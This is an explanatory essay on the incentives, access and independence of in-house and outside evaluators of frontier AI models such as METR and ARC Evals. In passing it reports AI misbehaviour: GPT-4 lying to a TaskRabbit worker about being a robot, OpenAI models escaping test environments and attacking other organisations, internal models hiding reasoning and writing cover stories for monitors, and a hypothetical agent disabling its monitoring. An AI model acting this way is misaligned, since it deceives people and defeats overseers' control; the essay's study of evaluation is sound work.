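# Independent AI evaluators and in-house lab testers: incentives, structure, access and credibility

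## Who tests frontier AI models, and what counts as independent?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes any model whose performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. Companies that build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test them for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour and publish their own accounts of the results. Outside organisations also test them. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that began as a project called ARC Evals, has done so since before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023.

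The usual argument for outside testers is that they have less to lose than a company's employees do by reporting a serious flaw in its model. But outsiders need the company's permission to test an unreleased model. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), the companies largely decide what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays and what becomes public. Whether outsiders are freer to report bad news depends a good deal on those terms, which vary by project.

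### What an evaluation is

Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" broadly, for any activity that measures or characterises an AI model, a system built on it, or the organisation that runs it. Testers of dangerous capabilities usually mean something narrower. Beth Barnes, who co-founded METR, described the method in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (Filan, 2024). The evaluator starts with a story of how something very bad might happen, works out what a model would have to do in it, and turns those activities into tasks that someone can run and score repeatedly. An evaluation in Barnes's sense is closer to a protocol than to a benchmark, which is usually just a data set. The protocol includes rules for checking that a failure comes from the model and not from a fault in the set-up.

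*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic. One of the easier tasks was to list the titles of the day's ten most read BBC news articles. The researchers connected each model to a scaffolding program, which carries out the actions the model chooses, such as running code or opening a web page, and returns the results to the model. A run ended when the model gave an answer or got stuck. A person then marked the run "complete", "partially complete" or "not complete" against written criteria. Retrieving any correct title from the BBC News home page was enough for "partially complete".

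Testers use a lot of judgement before they reach a score of this kind. The hardest tasks on the same list included a phishing attack on a real student, who had agreed to take part, and the models often refused to help. The researchers wanted to measure ability, not willingness, so they overwrote each refusal with a sentence such as "I will make a plan to accomplish this task" and let the model continue. In the phishing run they describe in detail, they did this ten times, which was about 6% of the agent's actions. Had they left the refusals in place, they would have reported a less capable agent. Failures are also ambiguous. Barnes told Filan that a research engineer from Anthropic had tried one of METR's harder tasks and scored nothing, having spent the whole time on an ambitious approach that did not work.

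Test results can inform a company's decision about whether to release a model. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a report on a model's capabilities goes to the company's Safety Advisory Group, which can ask for a "deep dive" that may include tests by outsiders, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). OpenAI commits to working with outsiders only where it judges that a deployment warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible".

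Results also go into the system card, a document in which the developer describes a new model's properties and risks. The developer writes it even when outsiders did some of the testing. More recently, results have also gone into risk reports, in which a company argues how dangerous its models are and why its safeguards are sufficient.

### First-, second- and third-party testing

People in the field sort testers by how independent they are of the developer. First-party testers work for the developer. *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* (Longpre, 2025) says these teams have a lot of expertise and deeper access than anyone else. Second-party testers are people the developer invites or contracts. Longpre's examples are OpenAI's red-teaming network, whose members deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. Third-party testers choose their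 own questions, and include any journalist, doctor or hobbyist hacker who finds a flaw in a public product. Longpre wants all three kinds of testing, partly because no company's staff can cover the languages and professions of roughly a billion users.

Other writers define "third party" differently. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) counted any entity "significantly or fully independent of the developer", and allowed for cases where the developer lets that entity choose its own method. Brundage and colleagues apply the term to outside assessors in general, including those who work with a company's confidential information under a contract the company has negotiated. Many of those assessors would be second parties on Longpre's scale. So when a company announces a "third-party evaluation", readers can't tell from the phrase alone who chose the questions.

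*FLARE-AI* (2026), which uses the same three-part scale as Longpre, attributes third parties' independence to a lack of conflicts of interest. This seems to assume too much, since someone who picks their own questions may still own shares in the developer or one of its rivals, or hope to work for one of them.

An organisation is also hard to classify because its independence can change from project to project, and sometimes within one. Kinniment and colleagues tested four agents. Two ran on the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI already offered to outside programmers, so the team could have tested them without an invitation. Another ran on a pre-release version that OpenAI had supplied to its invited red-teamers. The tasks and researchers were the same, but OpenAI had decided whether the pre-release agent could be tested at all.

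METR has advised companies as well as testing their models. Barnes told Filan that the group that became METR was the main source of the core ideas behind "responsible scaling policies", in which a developer names conditions under which it will stop scaling up its models. Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy. In October 2025 METR released recommendations it had made on OpenAI's own experiments with its gpt-oss models. This kind of work is closer to peer review than to first-party or third-party testing.

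### From ARC Evals to METR

Barnes, who had previously worked at DeepMind, left OpenAI in summer 2022 for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation led by Paul Christiano. The evaluation work there grew into a small team, ARC Evals, which ARC kept largely separate from its other research. On its 2023 home page, ARC Evals named Anthropic and OpenAI as partners and raised the possibility of one day certifying companies that met voluntary safety standards. It also said it had not yet completed what it would consider "an authoritative evaluation of an AI model".

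The labs invited the early tests. Barnes told Filan that OpenAI approached the team as part of the general red-teaming of GPT-4, and that Anthropic gave it early access to Claude. The team wanted to know whether a model could replicate and adapt on its own by making money, buying computing power with it, installing copies of itself on new machines, and changing course when a plan failed. The test did not require a model to steal its own weights (the numbers that define it), because Kinniment and colleagues wanted a threshold that would still be useful if someone else had leaked them. They chose to test replication and adaptation because it is much harder to put any upper limit on a system that can spread copies of itself outside human control.

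OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* briefly describes the tasks ARC tested, including phishing a particular person, setting up an open-source language model on a new server, and hiding its traces on the current server. In the best-known episode, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs, to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block bots. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The model, which the testers had prompted to reason out loud, wrote that it should not reveal this and should invent an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the CAPTCHA. ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at replicating autonomously.

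ARC's restricted access limits what that finding shows. ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further on the tasks in question), and it tested only versions earlier than the one OpenAI released. The released version had improvements relevant to those tasks, including a longer context (the amount of text a model can take in at once) and stronger problem-solving, and OpenAI acknowledged that weaknesses of this sort had limited the earlier versions. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test the final model, and do its own fine-tuning, before anyone could reach a "reliable judgement", but it released GPT-4 before that work was done.

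The fuller study by Kinniment and colleagues covered twelve tasks and 48 runs, with one of the four agents built on Anthropic's Claude. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In the phishing run, which took more than a hundred actions, the agent researched a different person with the same name as its target and based the email on what it found. Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from autonomous replication, but warned that better scaffolding or fine-tuning could produce a more dangerous agent from the same model, and that the tests gave no good assurance about the next generation. The GPT-4 work held up fairly well until at least mid-2024. Barnes told Filan that the team had forecast how soon members of the public would find abilities it had missed, and that the number of such surprises was at the low end of the forecast.

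ARC Evals announced in September 2023 that it would leave ARC. On 4 December 2023 it became a separate nonprofit under the name METR.

### Evaluation and audit

By May 2024 some people thought METR was an auditor. On 30 May Barnes published a clarification that METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Barnes told Filan that METR had no official role in reporting what it found and no power to tell a company what to do. It was more like the people who measure the air quality in a chicken barn than the people who write angry letters about the chickens. Barnes also said that METR had worked with the companies under non-disclosure agreements, so it had to ask permission afterwards to publish research based on that work.

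Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. The GPT-4 tests fell short of this definition because the testers had no agreed standard to apply, did not examine OpenAI's records, and finished with a list of experiments still to run.

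Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) used the word "audit" more broadly than METR. It treated evaluations of AI systems as one of five kinds of audit and called in-house staff who do such work "internal auditors". METR's narrower usage seems better for a reader who has to decide how much to rely on a result, because an audit is supposed to end in a conclusion about the company that others can act on, while a capability test shows what testers got a model to do in the time they had.

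Since 2024 METR has moved some way towards the auditor's role. Its list of updates includes an October 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and four more reviews of Anthropic's risk reporting between March and November 2026. In these reviews METR checked a company's written claims, which it did not do in its 2023 tests. It also ran pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 2026. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at OpenAI, carried out with a Redwood Research employee, also found vulnerabilities.

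Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for grading how much confidence an audit can give. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two out of reach for now. Staff of METR and Apollo Research are among the co-authors and would presumably do some of the auditing if the proposal were adopted, though the low rating also reflects poorly on their own current work.

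### Independence of money, access and publication

"Independent" can mean at least three things when applied to an evaluator, and an evaluator can have one without the others. AEF-1, a standard for third-party evaluations, treats them separately as independence, access and transparency. METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) mentions that METR staff contributed to the standard.

An evaluator is financially independent if its income does not depend on the company it examines. METR is funded mainly by donations and has taken no funding from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free model access from them. Personal holdings also matter. Barnes, who left OpenAI with equity in the company, told Filan about pledging 80% of it to charity and selling all of it during 2023.

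An evaluator has independent access when it can see what the question requires without depending on the company's goodwill. ARC Evals lacked this in 2023, when OpenAI chose which versions of GPT-4 the evaluator could test and whether it could fine-tune them. Government testers can also depend on one another for access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examines Kenya's part in an international exercise on testing AI agents. Kenya contributed new tasks on fraud and phishing, but the tests ran on the lead participant's platform, and there is no record of Kenya running any itself. The study treats independence as a property of the whole arrangement, including who controls computing power and model access, which seems sensible given the GPT-4 tests.

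Independence of publication means that the evaluator can report an unwelcome result without the company's consent. A non-disclosure agreement can remove that independence even from a tester who has never accepted any money. Barnes had also signed a non-disparagement clause when leaving OpenAI, but considered it the lesser constraint because confidentiality already covered nearly everything learned through private work with the company.

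The more a company shows an outsider, the more it will usually want to keep unpublished. A journalist who tests a public chatbot can publish everything but cannot see the company's internal records. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators with nearly the same access as employees. Within two months, Kalkar and colleagues reported tensions over what those evaluators could publish.

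## Why might an in-house tester play down a model's failures?

An in-house tester usually sees more of a model than an outsider does. But the company that built the model pays the tester, sets the launch date and decides what to publish. A tester who hopes the model will pass, or who is short of time, can reach a milder result without lying, through ordinary choices about which tests to run and when to stop. Reporters have documented some of these pressures well, especially deadlines. It is much harder to show that a pressure changed a particular finding, because that requires knowing what the tester would otherwise have done.

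### Shares in the employer

AI companies pay many of their staff partly in equity, meaning shares or options to buy shares later at a fixed price. If a tester's finding delays a release and the share price falls, the tester loses money. Anthropic disclosed its staff's equity holdings before its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. According to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026), staff held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average price of $2.91, and over 1.1 billion other equity awards. At the offer price of $83 a share, these were worth nearly $250 billion, and the company had only about 5,300 employees.

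*Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) puts the average Anthropic employee's worth at over $40 million. Early staff pull the average up, but Cameron cites an estimate that up to 2,800 people hold more than $10 million each. Someone with $10 million in shares loses $1 million when the price drops by a tenth.

Since the listing, staff have been able to see that happen in a single day. On the first day of trading, the shares opened at $111.50 and were back to about $95 by mid-afternoon, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Staff could sell 10% of their shares that day (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*), so most of their wealth still depended on the later price. Dina also noted that Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth had slowed from 144% to 47%. Investors already worried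 about growth would presumably dislike a delayed release.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that Anthropic's prospectus played down both the danger of its technology and the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety. This is a critic's judgement of a document written for investors, not evidence of how anyone scored a test. But investors can now read the company's risk reports too, and a blunt sentence in one could move the share price.

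### The argument over whether safety staff should hold equity

In a public online exchange, a recruit to Anthropic whose work would affect Claude's character planned to accept equity. A critic replied that people in such jobs should make sure they would not lose huge sums if they concluded that further training or deployment was unsafe.

Another Anthropic employee answered that the shares had very little effect on their decisions. This employee had made a legally binding pledge to give half of the shares to charity, and could not recall thinking about their value while arguing internally for measures that would cost the company money. Friends, colleagues and a secure, high-status job seemed to the employee to be much larger sources of bias. Someone else objected that people do not notice everything that influences them. The employee agreed that this was a risk and said outsiders were entitled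 not to believe the denial.

The same employee also argued that giving up the shares would change little, because colleagues had far more money destined for similar causes, which would leave this person with 99% as much altruistic reason to want Anthropic to succeed. That may well be right about one person's shares, but it makes the conflict of interest across the whole staff look worse. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic matches some employees' donations by up to three to one, and that the total rises and falls with the share price. With a full match, a $10 fall in the price could cost charities $40 for each share an employee has pledged. A tester with no interest in personal wealth might still hesitate over a finding that would reduce funding for causes they cared about.

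The recruit accepted that the conflict was real but decided to take the equity for now, partly because of donations, family and the freedom to change career. A company could instead pay safety staff entirely in cash, and as much in total as other researchers. If it paid them less, some good researchers would probably choose to work on making models more capable. Cash would not remove every bias, because a tester who annoys a manager can still lose their salary. Another participant thought equity might help inside the company, because colleagues may take a warning more seriously if the person giving it would also lose money from it.

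### Launch dates

Press reports of hurried testing at OpenAI go back to GPT-4o, which the company launched in May 2024. That July, the Washington Post reported that testers had squeezed the evaluations for catastrophic risks into one week, despite complaints from employees. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. One person told the newspaper, "We basically failed at the process."

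A member of OpenAI's testing team gave a more favourable account, saying that one week was enough to complete the tests, though the timing had been tight and the team did not want to repeat it. The team had rehearsed and lined up human evaluators in several cities. It had also agreed with the company's leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. A spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners.

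The evidence that testing was rushed is therefore strong, but it is unclear whether the rush affected the results. Employees had expected the model to pass, and the fallback made bad news easier to report, since OpenAI could have kept its launch date anyway. On the other hand, the team had warned the company's Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results.

*OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025) summarises an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* compares six months for GPT-4 with sometimes less than a week for newer models, and quotes a current tester who called the change "reckless". Duration is only a rough guide to thoroughness, because a team that already has its tests can run in days what took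 months to design. But the team can't investigate a strange result at length in those few days.

The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees emailed executives to warn about poor security around the models OpenAI was testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. Months later, OpenAI's models escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations. OpenAI has said that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on the problems people report. The employees did speak up, so the episode is evidence about executives' priorities, not about testers softening their results. But a tester who has seen one warning change nothing may put less effort into the next.

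### Managers and careers

Managers decide who gets promoted, who works on what and who keeps a job. In October 2026 three people whom OpenAI had just dismissed, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, alleged that the company had punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denied this and said it had fired them for mishandling sensitive information, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Even if OpenAI's account is right, some OpenAI employees will probably be more careful about talking to outsiders. In 2024 the Washington Post's sources had already given fear of retaliation as their reason for staying anonymous.

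Other people leave by choice. David Robinson helped draft OpenAI's risk framework and oversaw the safety reports for twelve frontier launches. After resigning, Robinson wrote in *The Atlantic* that the company had hurried from one launch to the next without enough caution, according to a Xinhua news agency report in 新京报, *离职员工爆料OpenAI风险意识不足* (2026). Departures like this can make a testing team more relaxed about risk without anyone changing their mind, because the most worried people are the most likely to leave.

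### What the company publishes

A tester can also write a frank report that the public never sees. OpenAI released its GPT-4.1 models in April 2025 without the kind of safety report it had published for earlier ones, according to CyberScoop. SplxAI, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, then found GPT-4.1 three times more likely than its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow intentional misuse. Without a report, outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had found the weakness and hidden it or had never run a comparable test.

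Even a lab's own staff may not know enough to object when a published report leaves something out. In April 2025 a former OpenAI employee told a journalist that safety procedures were so compartmentalised that it was never clear what the company had promised, or whether anyone had done it.

### Playing down a failure without a false statement

Suppose a company wants to know whether its coding agent ever switches off the software that monitors it. On short, ordinary tasks, the agent does so in one of every 200 runs on average. A tester who tries 50 such tasks has about a 78% chance (0.995^50) of seeing no incident. If none occurs, the tester can truthfully write, "In 50 runs we observed no attempt to disable monitoring." But if customers run the agent a million times a day, it will switch off its monitoring about 5,000 times a day.

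The tester could have given the model more demanding tests. Suppose the agent misbehaves in one of every 20 runs on long tasks, where the monitoring software interferes with its work. Fifty such runs would miss the problem only about 8% of the time. If the agent misbehaves a tenth as often on short tasks, the tester would need about 500 of them to do as well. But long tasks take time to write, so a launch four days away gives the tester a defensible reason to skip them.

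A tester can also play down failures by choosing when to stop testing. If a run goes wrong, the tester may suspect a fault in the set-up, fix it and start again. Often that is correct, but a tester who looks for faults only after unwelcome results will discard more failures than successes. A more careful report of the 50 clean runs would add that they are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate of nearly 6%.

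The choice of version matters too, as it did in ARC's tests of GPT-4. According to Borgmann's *OpenAI Prioritizes Speed Over Safety in AI Race*, the Financial Times also reported that OpenAI often tested earlier versions of a model instead of the final one. An honest tester might make any of these choices to save time or computing power. Readers of the finished report cannot tell whether the reason was saving resources or wishful thinking unless the tester lists what was left out.

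### Employees' doubts in November 2026

By late 2026, many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, according to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). These people said the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also said they feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

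OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even when this was costly, and that it had already delayed part of a recent model's training to allow more security work.

The article appeared five days after Anthropic's listing had made most of its staff rich on paper. Owning shares does not stop every employee from thinking their employer's models are dangerous, or from telling a reporter, which counts against the crudest form of the equity argument. But it is easier to confide in a reporter anonymously than to sign a risk report that could delay a launch. Employees' fears about executives also do not show that anyone overruled a test.

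Some of what Mills heard also suggests that testers' judgement matters more as models improve. The most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. A tester who reads an innocent explanation in a model's reasoning has to decide whether to believe it, and a tester hoping for a launch may believe it too soon.

### Why companies also want to find failures

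A company that misses a serious flaw can lose customers and its reputation, and the people it harms may sue. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the industry, wrote *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026) the day the news broke. He predicted that the headline about ignored warnings would be "Exhibit One" in any lawsuit over the damage OpenAI's agents had done.

Companies sometimes act on bad news against their commercial interests. In August 2026, OpenAI delayed a model called Astra because hackers might use it to outpace defenders, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Anthropic had disclosed breaches of its own on 30 July and said it had stopped testing its technology on cybersecurity problems. Anthropic's decision is harder to judge, since a company that stops dangerous tests also stops learning from them. Companies also pay people to find flaws. Google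 paid $12 million in one year to researchers who found problems in its software, according to Longpre, but few such rewards exist for flaws specific to AI.

Many in-house testers took the job to prevent harm, and finding a striking failure can build a safety researcher's reputation. They also know the systems best, and can compare a model with earlier versions that no outsider has seen, ask the people who trained it about an odd result and test again the next morning. The pressure to play down a failure probably also depends on its type. A model that is alarmingly good at hacking may impress customers as well as worry them, while one that deceives its users only embarrasses the lab.

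Most of these motives encourage a company to find and fix flaws much more than to publish them. If staff can fix a flaw before launch and outsiders are unlikely to discover it, the company gets nearly all the benefit of finding it without the bad press of disclosing it. Disclosure makes more commercial sense when users would find the flaw within days, or when the company has to explain a delay. The incentive to keep quiet is strongest when staff cannot fix the flaw in time and outsiders cannot see it, as with a model that only employees use. Even then, the company wants to know about the flaw so that staff can work around it. A written warning can later become evidence in court, which gives managers a reason to act on it but also a reason to prefer that nobody writes it down.

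## What pressures do outside evaluators face instead?

An outside evaluator with no shares in a developer and no product to sell loses nothing when the developer delays a release. If the evaluator finds a real flaw the company missed, people will take its next report more seriously. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly argues that society needs forthright risk assessments and is more likely to get them from people without commercial or contractual ties to AI developers.

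Outsiders need a company's permission to test an unreleased model, and that permission usually comes with a contract, so the evaluators with the most access are rarely free of ties to the company. They may worry about losing access or hope for more work. Many use the company's models for free, know its staff socially and could end up working there. They also know that alarming results get the most attention.

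### Losing access

AI companies voluntarily let outsiders test private models, and "as a result, you have to stay on their good side," former METR researcher Lawrence Chan said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Chan thought that short testing windows and limited access were "downstream of this problem". An evaluator who depends on a company for future access will find it hard to refuse a test that lasts only a few days, and a short test finds fewer failures. The resulting report may understate the model's risks even if the evaluator publishes everything.

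Brundage and colleagues write that outside assessors may feel implicit pressure to avoid findings or disclosures that could endanger their access to future models. This pressure can work without any threat from the company. Staff of METR and Apollo Research helped write the paper, so it partly describes their own position, which makes the claim more believable than the same charge from a rival.

In *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI reports hearing from insiders that they cannot say or do anything publicly against AI companies without losing access. The insiders are anonymous, and the adviser has an interest, since the essay suggests that people who fund evaluations should support ControlAI instead. The claim also seems too broad, because METR was still reviewing Anthropic's risk reporting months after finding vulnerabilities in the company's monitoring.

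Companies are fairly open to hearing about vulnerabilities, though, because engineers can fix them. It would be more telling if an evaluator publicly advised against a release and the company still invited it to test the next model, but such cases are hard to find. Leicht observed in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that evaluators rarely recommend whether or how a company should release a model, because they know they have little say in the decision.

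Companies can also influence the public record by choosing when to invite outside evaluators. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) warns that developers may be more willing to commission one-off reviews when they expect good results. If a company with ten systems invites evaluators to examine only the seven it is confident about, even honest evaluators could produce seven favourable reports.

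People who test public products don't need an invitation, but *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* notes that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation, and that companies' policies often discouraged it.

How much an evaluator fears being shut out by developers depends on what other work it can do. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, wrote that Redwood does not depend much on official relationships with developers, and that losing them would be "a bummer" but "by no means an existential threat". METR would probably lose more, because assessing companies' private models is a central part of its work.

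### Repeat contracts and free model use

An evaluator who works for a fee may also soften a report to win the next contract. Kalkar and colleagues argue that evaluators have a reason to be lenient when companies can choose among them. Apollo Research generally charges a fair market price and refuses work where payment depends on the outcome, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). This prevents a client from buying a favourable answer in a particular test, but Apollo still has an incentive to win repeat business.

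*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) uses the term "evaluator capture" for the risk that an evaluator becomes less informative because its revenue comes from the companies it evaluates. One of its real-world examples is Meta's private testing of 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, before the release of Llama 4. Such testing can mislead readers even if no score is falsified, because if the 27 variants are equally good, the highest-scoring one will look better than it is through luck.

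The study also simulated evaluator capture. Early access and extra places on the leaderboard helped the company best able to use them, regardless of its approach to safety. The researchers had set the early-access effect high enough to stand out from random variation, so the simulation shows how capture could work but provides little evidence of how common or large it is.

Free model access can create a milder dependence. METR uses the free access it gets from AI companies for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. If a company withdrew that access over a disputed finding, METR would have to pay for its use or cut back on work unrelated to the finding.

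### Friends, shared offices and future jobs

Kalkar and colleagues say the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the companies' own staff. They cite researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US nonprofit, who found "much cultural or social entanglement" between the two groups. Evaluators and employees often know the same people and think about AI risk in similar ways.

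An evaluator's friendships can affect a report in at least two ways. The evaluator may not want to embarrass a friend, or may never think of a question because everyone they know shares the same assumption. Disclosing the friendship helps readers with the first problem but does little about the second. Kalkar and colleagues cite research on expert judgement which found that bias can affect what experts notice and which evidence they pursue, even when they mean well.

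Shared offices probably strengthen these ties. An embedded evaluator who spends six months beside a company's monitoring team will understand its systems much better than a visitor, but will also know whose work a harsh report would criticise. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators to limit this familiarity, though each newcomer has to learn the company's systems.

Friendship may not even be necessary. *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes an experiment in which one AI model defended a decision that the evidence didn't quite support, and another model audited that decision. In one case, the first model defended certifying a system for release even though the system performed poorly on some small-business support requests. The auditor gave an initial verdict, received the first model's reply, and then gave a final verdict.

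In 12% of cases, the auditor dropped its objection after the first model sent a reply containing no new evidence. A reminder to stay independent and rely on evidence cut this to 4%. When the first model had no chance to reply, the auditor wrongly approved none of 25 cases. The experiment had only 150 cases, and language models may be easier to persuade than people, so the percentages are a poor guide to human evaluators. But the auditor had no friendships or salary at stake, so hearing the company's side at length might soften a human evaluator's verdict too, even without any personal incentive.

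Evaluators may also want a job at a company they examine. METR's *Careers* page advertises base salaries competitive with those of top AI labs, which suggests that it recruits from the same pool, but as a nonprofit it has no shares to offer. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators may soften findings because they hope to be hired later. The same hope could sometimes make them more critical, since a researcher might impress a lab by finding a flaw that its own staff had missed.

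The essay by ControlAI's adviser lists several ties between evaluators and AI companies. Two co-founders of Apollo Research left for Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI systems, and another employee went to Google DeepMind. Paul Christiano, who led ARC when it tested GPT-4 and was later head of safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, once shared a house with Anthropic's chief executive. One commenter objected that the two had shared the house nine years ago and that the author should show how it had affected Christiano's work. Another said that expertise is rare, so some movement between evaluators and companies is inevitable.

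The objections are fair about individuals, because an old friendship is weak evidence that someone softened a report. The ties matter more when nearly everyone qualified to review a company has them, because a second opinion will often come from the same social circle.

### An invented example

This hypothetical example shows how the pressures might combine. Suppose a model fails in a way that could be a real flaw or a fault in the test set-up. The tester can report the failure without hedging or stay quiet. A tester who cares only about personal gain will report it if the expected gains exceed the expected losses.

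In a hypothetical case, a tester who stays quiet has a 5% chance of later being blamed for missing a real flaw, and that blame would cost the tester $200,000. Avoiding it is therefore worth $10,000 to any tester, inside or outside the lab. A tester employed by the developer also owns $2 million in its shares and sees a 30% chance that the report will lower the shares' value by 1%. Delaying the launch would cost that employee another $20,000 in career prospects.

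Two outside evaluators own no shares, and each would gain reputation worth $15,000 by reporting the failure. One relies on donations and estimates a 10% chance that reporting would lose it access worth $100,000. The other works under contract and estimates a 10% chance that reporting would lose it $300,000 of business.

| Tester | Expected gain from reporting | Expected cost of reporting | Choice |
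|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | $10,000 | $6,000 + $20,000 = $26,000 | Stays quiet |
| Donation-funded evaluator | $10,000 + $15,000 = $25,000 | 10% × $100,000 = $10,000 | Reports |
| Contractor | $10,000 + $15,000 = $25,000 | 10% × $300,000 = $30,000 | Stays quiet |

The contractor works outside the company but makes the same choice as the employee. The donation-funded evaluator reports the failure only while its access seems fairly secure. At a 25% chance of losing access, the expected cost is $25,000, which cancels the gain from reporting, and above 25% this evaluator stays silent too. A company could therefore silence it without offering any money, by leaving it unsure whether it will be invited back.

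Taking away the employee's shares would not change the result, because the career cost alone is twice the gain. But the employee's shareholding in the example is modest. If it were worth $40 million, roughly the average holding at Anthropic after its listing, the expected loss from a fall in the share price would be $120,000.

The example leaves out professional honesty, a large omission. Many testers would report the failure whatever they stood to lose. Even a contractor who cared only a little about honesty might report it, since they would need to value a clear conscience at just over $5,000, compared with more than $16,000 for the employee.

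It also leaves out rival evaluators, who might publish the failure anyway if they are testing the same model. That makes staying quiet riskier. If the chance of blame rises from 5% to 15%, avoiding blame is worth $30,000, which is enough for all three testers to report. This protection is weakest for internal models that only one outside organisation has seen.

Finally, the example includes no penalty for a false alarm. If the reward in reputation were $150,000 instead of $15,000, the donation-funded evaluator would gain $160,000 by reporting at full strength, and would do so even if it were certain to lose its access. It would have no reason to check first whether the failure came from the set-up.

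### The attraction of alarming findings

When OpenAI's o1 was a recent model, Leicht argued that evaluators already had reasons to produce dramatic results. News about a frightening new ability does well in the media and online. A model's tendencies in ordinary use are harder to turn into a story, and misbehavior in 1% of runs makes almost as good a headline as misbehavior in 50%. An evaluator looking for attention therefore has little reason to spend weeks finding out which figure is right.

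Some evaluators may benefit from alarm in another way. Leicht noted that many prominent ones shared funders with policy groups that wanted governments to require evaluations. Opponents could say these groups were lobbying to create work for their sister organisations. The connection gives sceptics an easy reason to dismiss a result, even though it doesn't make the result wrong. Evaluators also lose credibility if they repeatedly sound alarmed about models that then cause little harm.

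AI companies do not always mind alarming results. Leicht suggested that a finding about a model's ability to scheme or plan can support OpenAI's claim to be getting closer to human-level AI. Developers can promote such results by deciding who gets access and what to put in a system card. Fear of losing access is therefore unlikely to cancel out the temptation to exaggerate. An evaluator might overstate a model's power, which the company can tolerate, and also be too gentle about the company's carelessness, because the company would resent harsher criticism.

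Paying evaluators by the number of flaws they find would make exaggeration worse. Kalkar and colleagues would bar both bonuses for finding more failures and payment that depends on a favourable result. This seems right for an overall assessment of a model, because readers need to know how serious the problems are, not only how many were found.

### METR's statement on its working relationships

The best direct evidence of these pressures comes from METR. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and private information. METR acknowledged that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that this affected the design of the exercise and some judgement calls. For example, it let companies withdraw silently and set "a relatively high bar" for objecting when a company wanted to remove information.

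METR also said that it had sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. A careful researcher with no ties to the companies might have left them out too. The omissions show bias only if METR would have kept equally weak claims that made a company look good, and its statement is not enough to determine that.

The companies had no right to approve METR's public report, but METR removed some details that had supported key claims and did not flag every removal. It had little to gain from disclosing these compromises, so the admission is credible. METR stands by its conclusions and is confident that the compromises did not affect them, but this is harder to check because outsiders cannot see what it left out.

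The statement only partly fits the invented example, in which a tester can either report a failure or stay quiet. METR published a critical assessment but gave way on smaller matters, such as which details to fight for. A series of small concessions is harder for readers to notice than a missing report, and probably easier for an evaluator to justify to itself.

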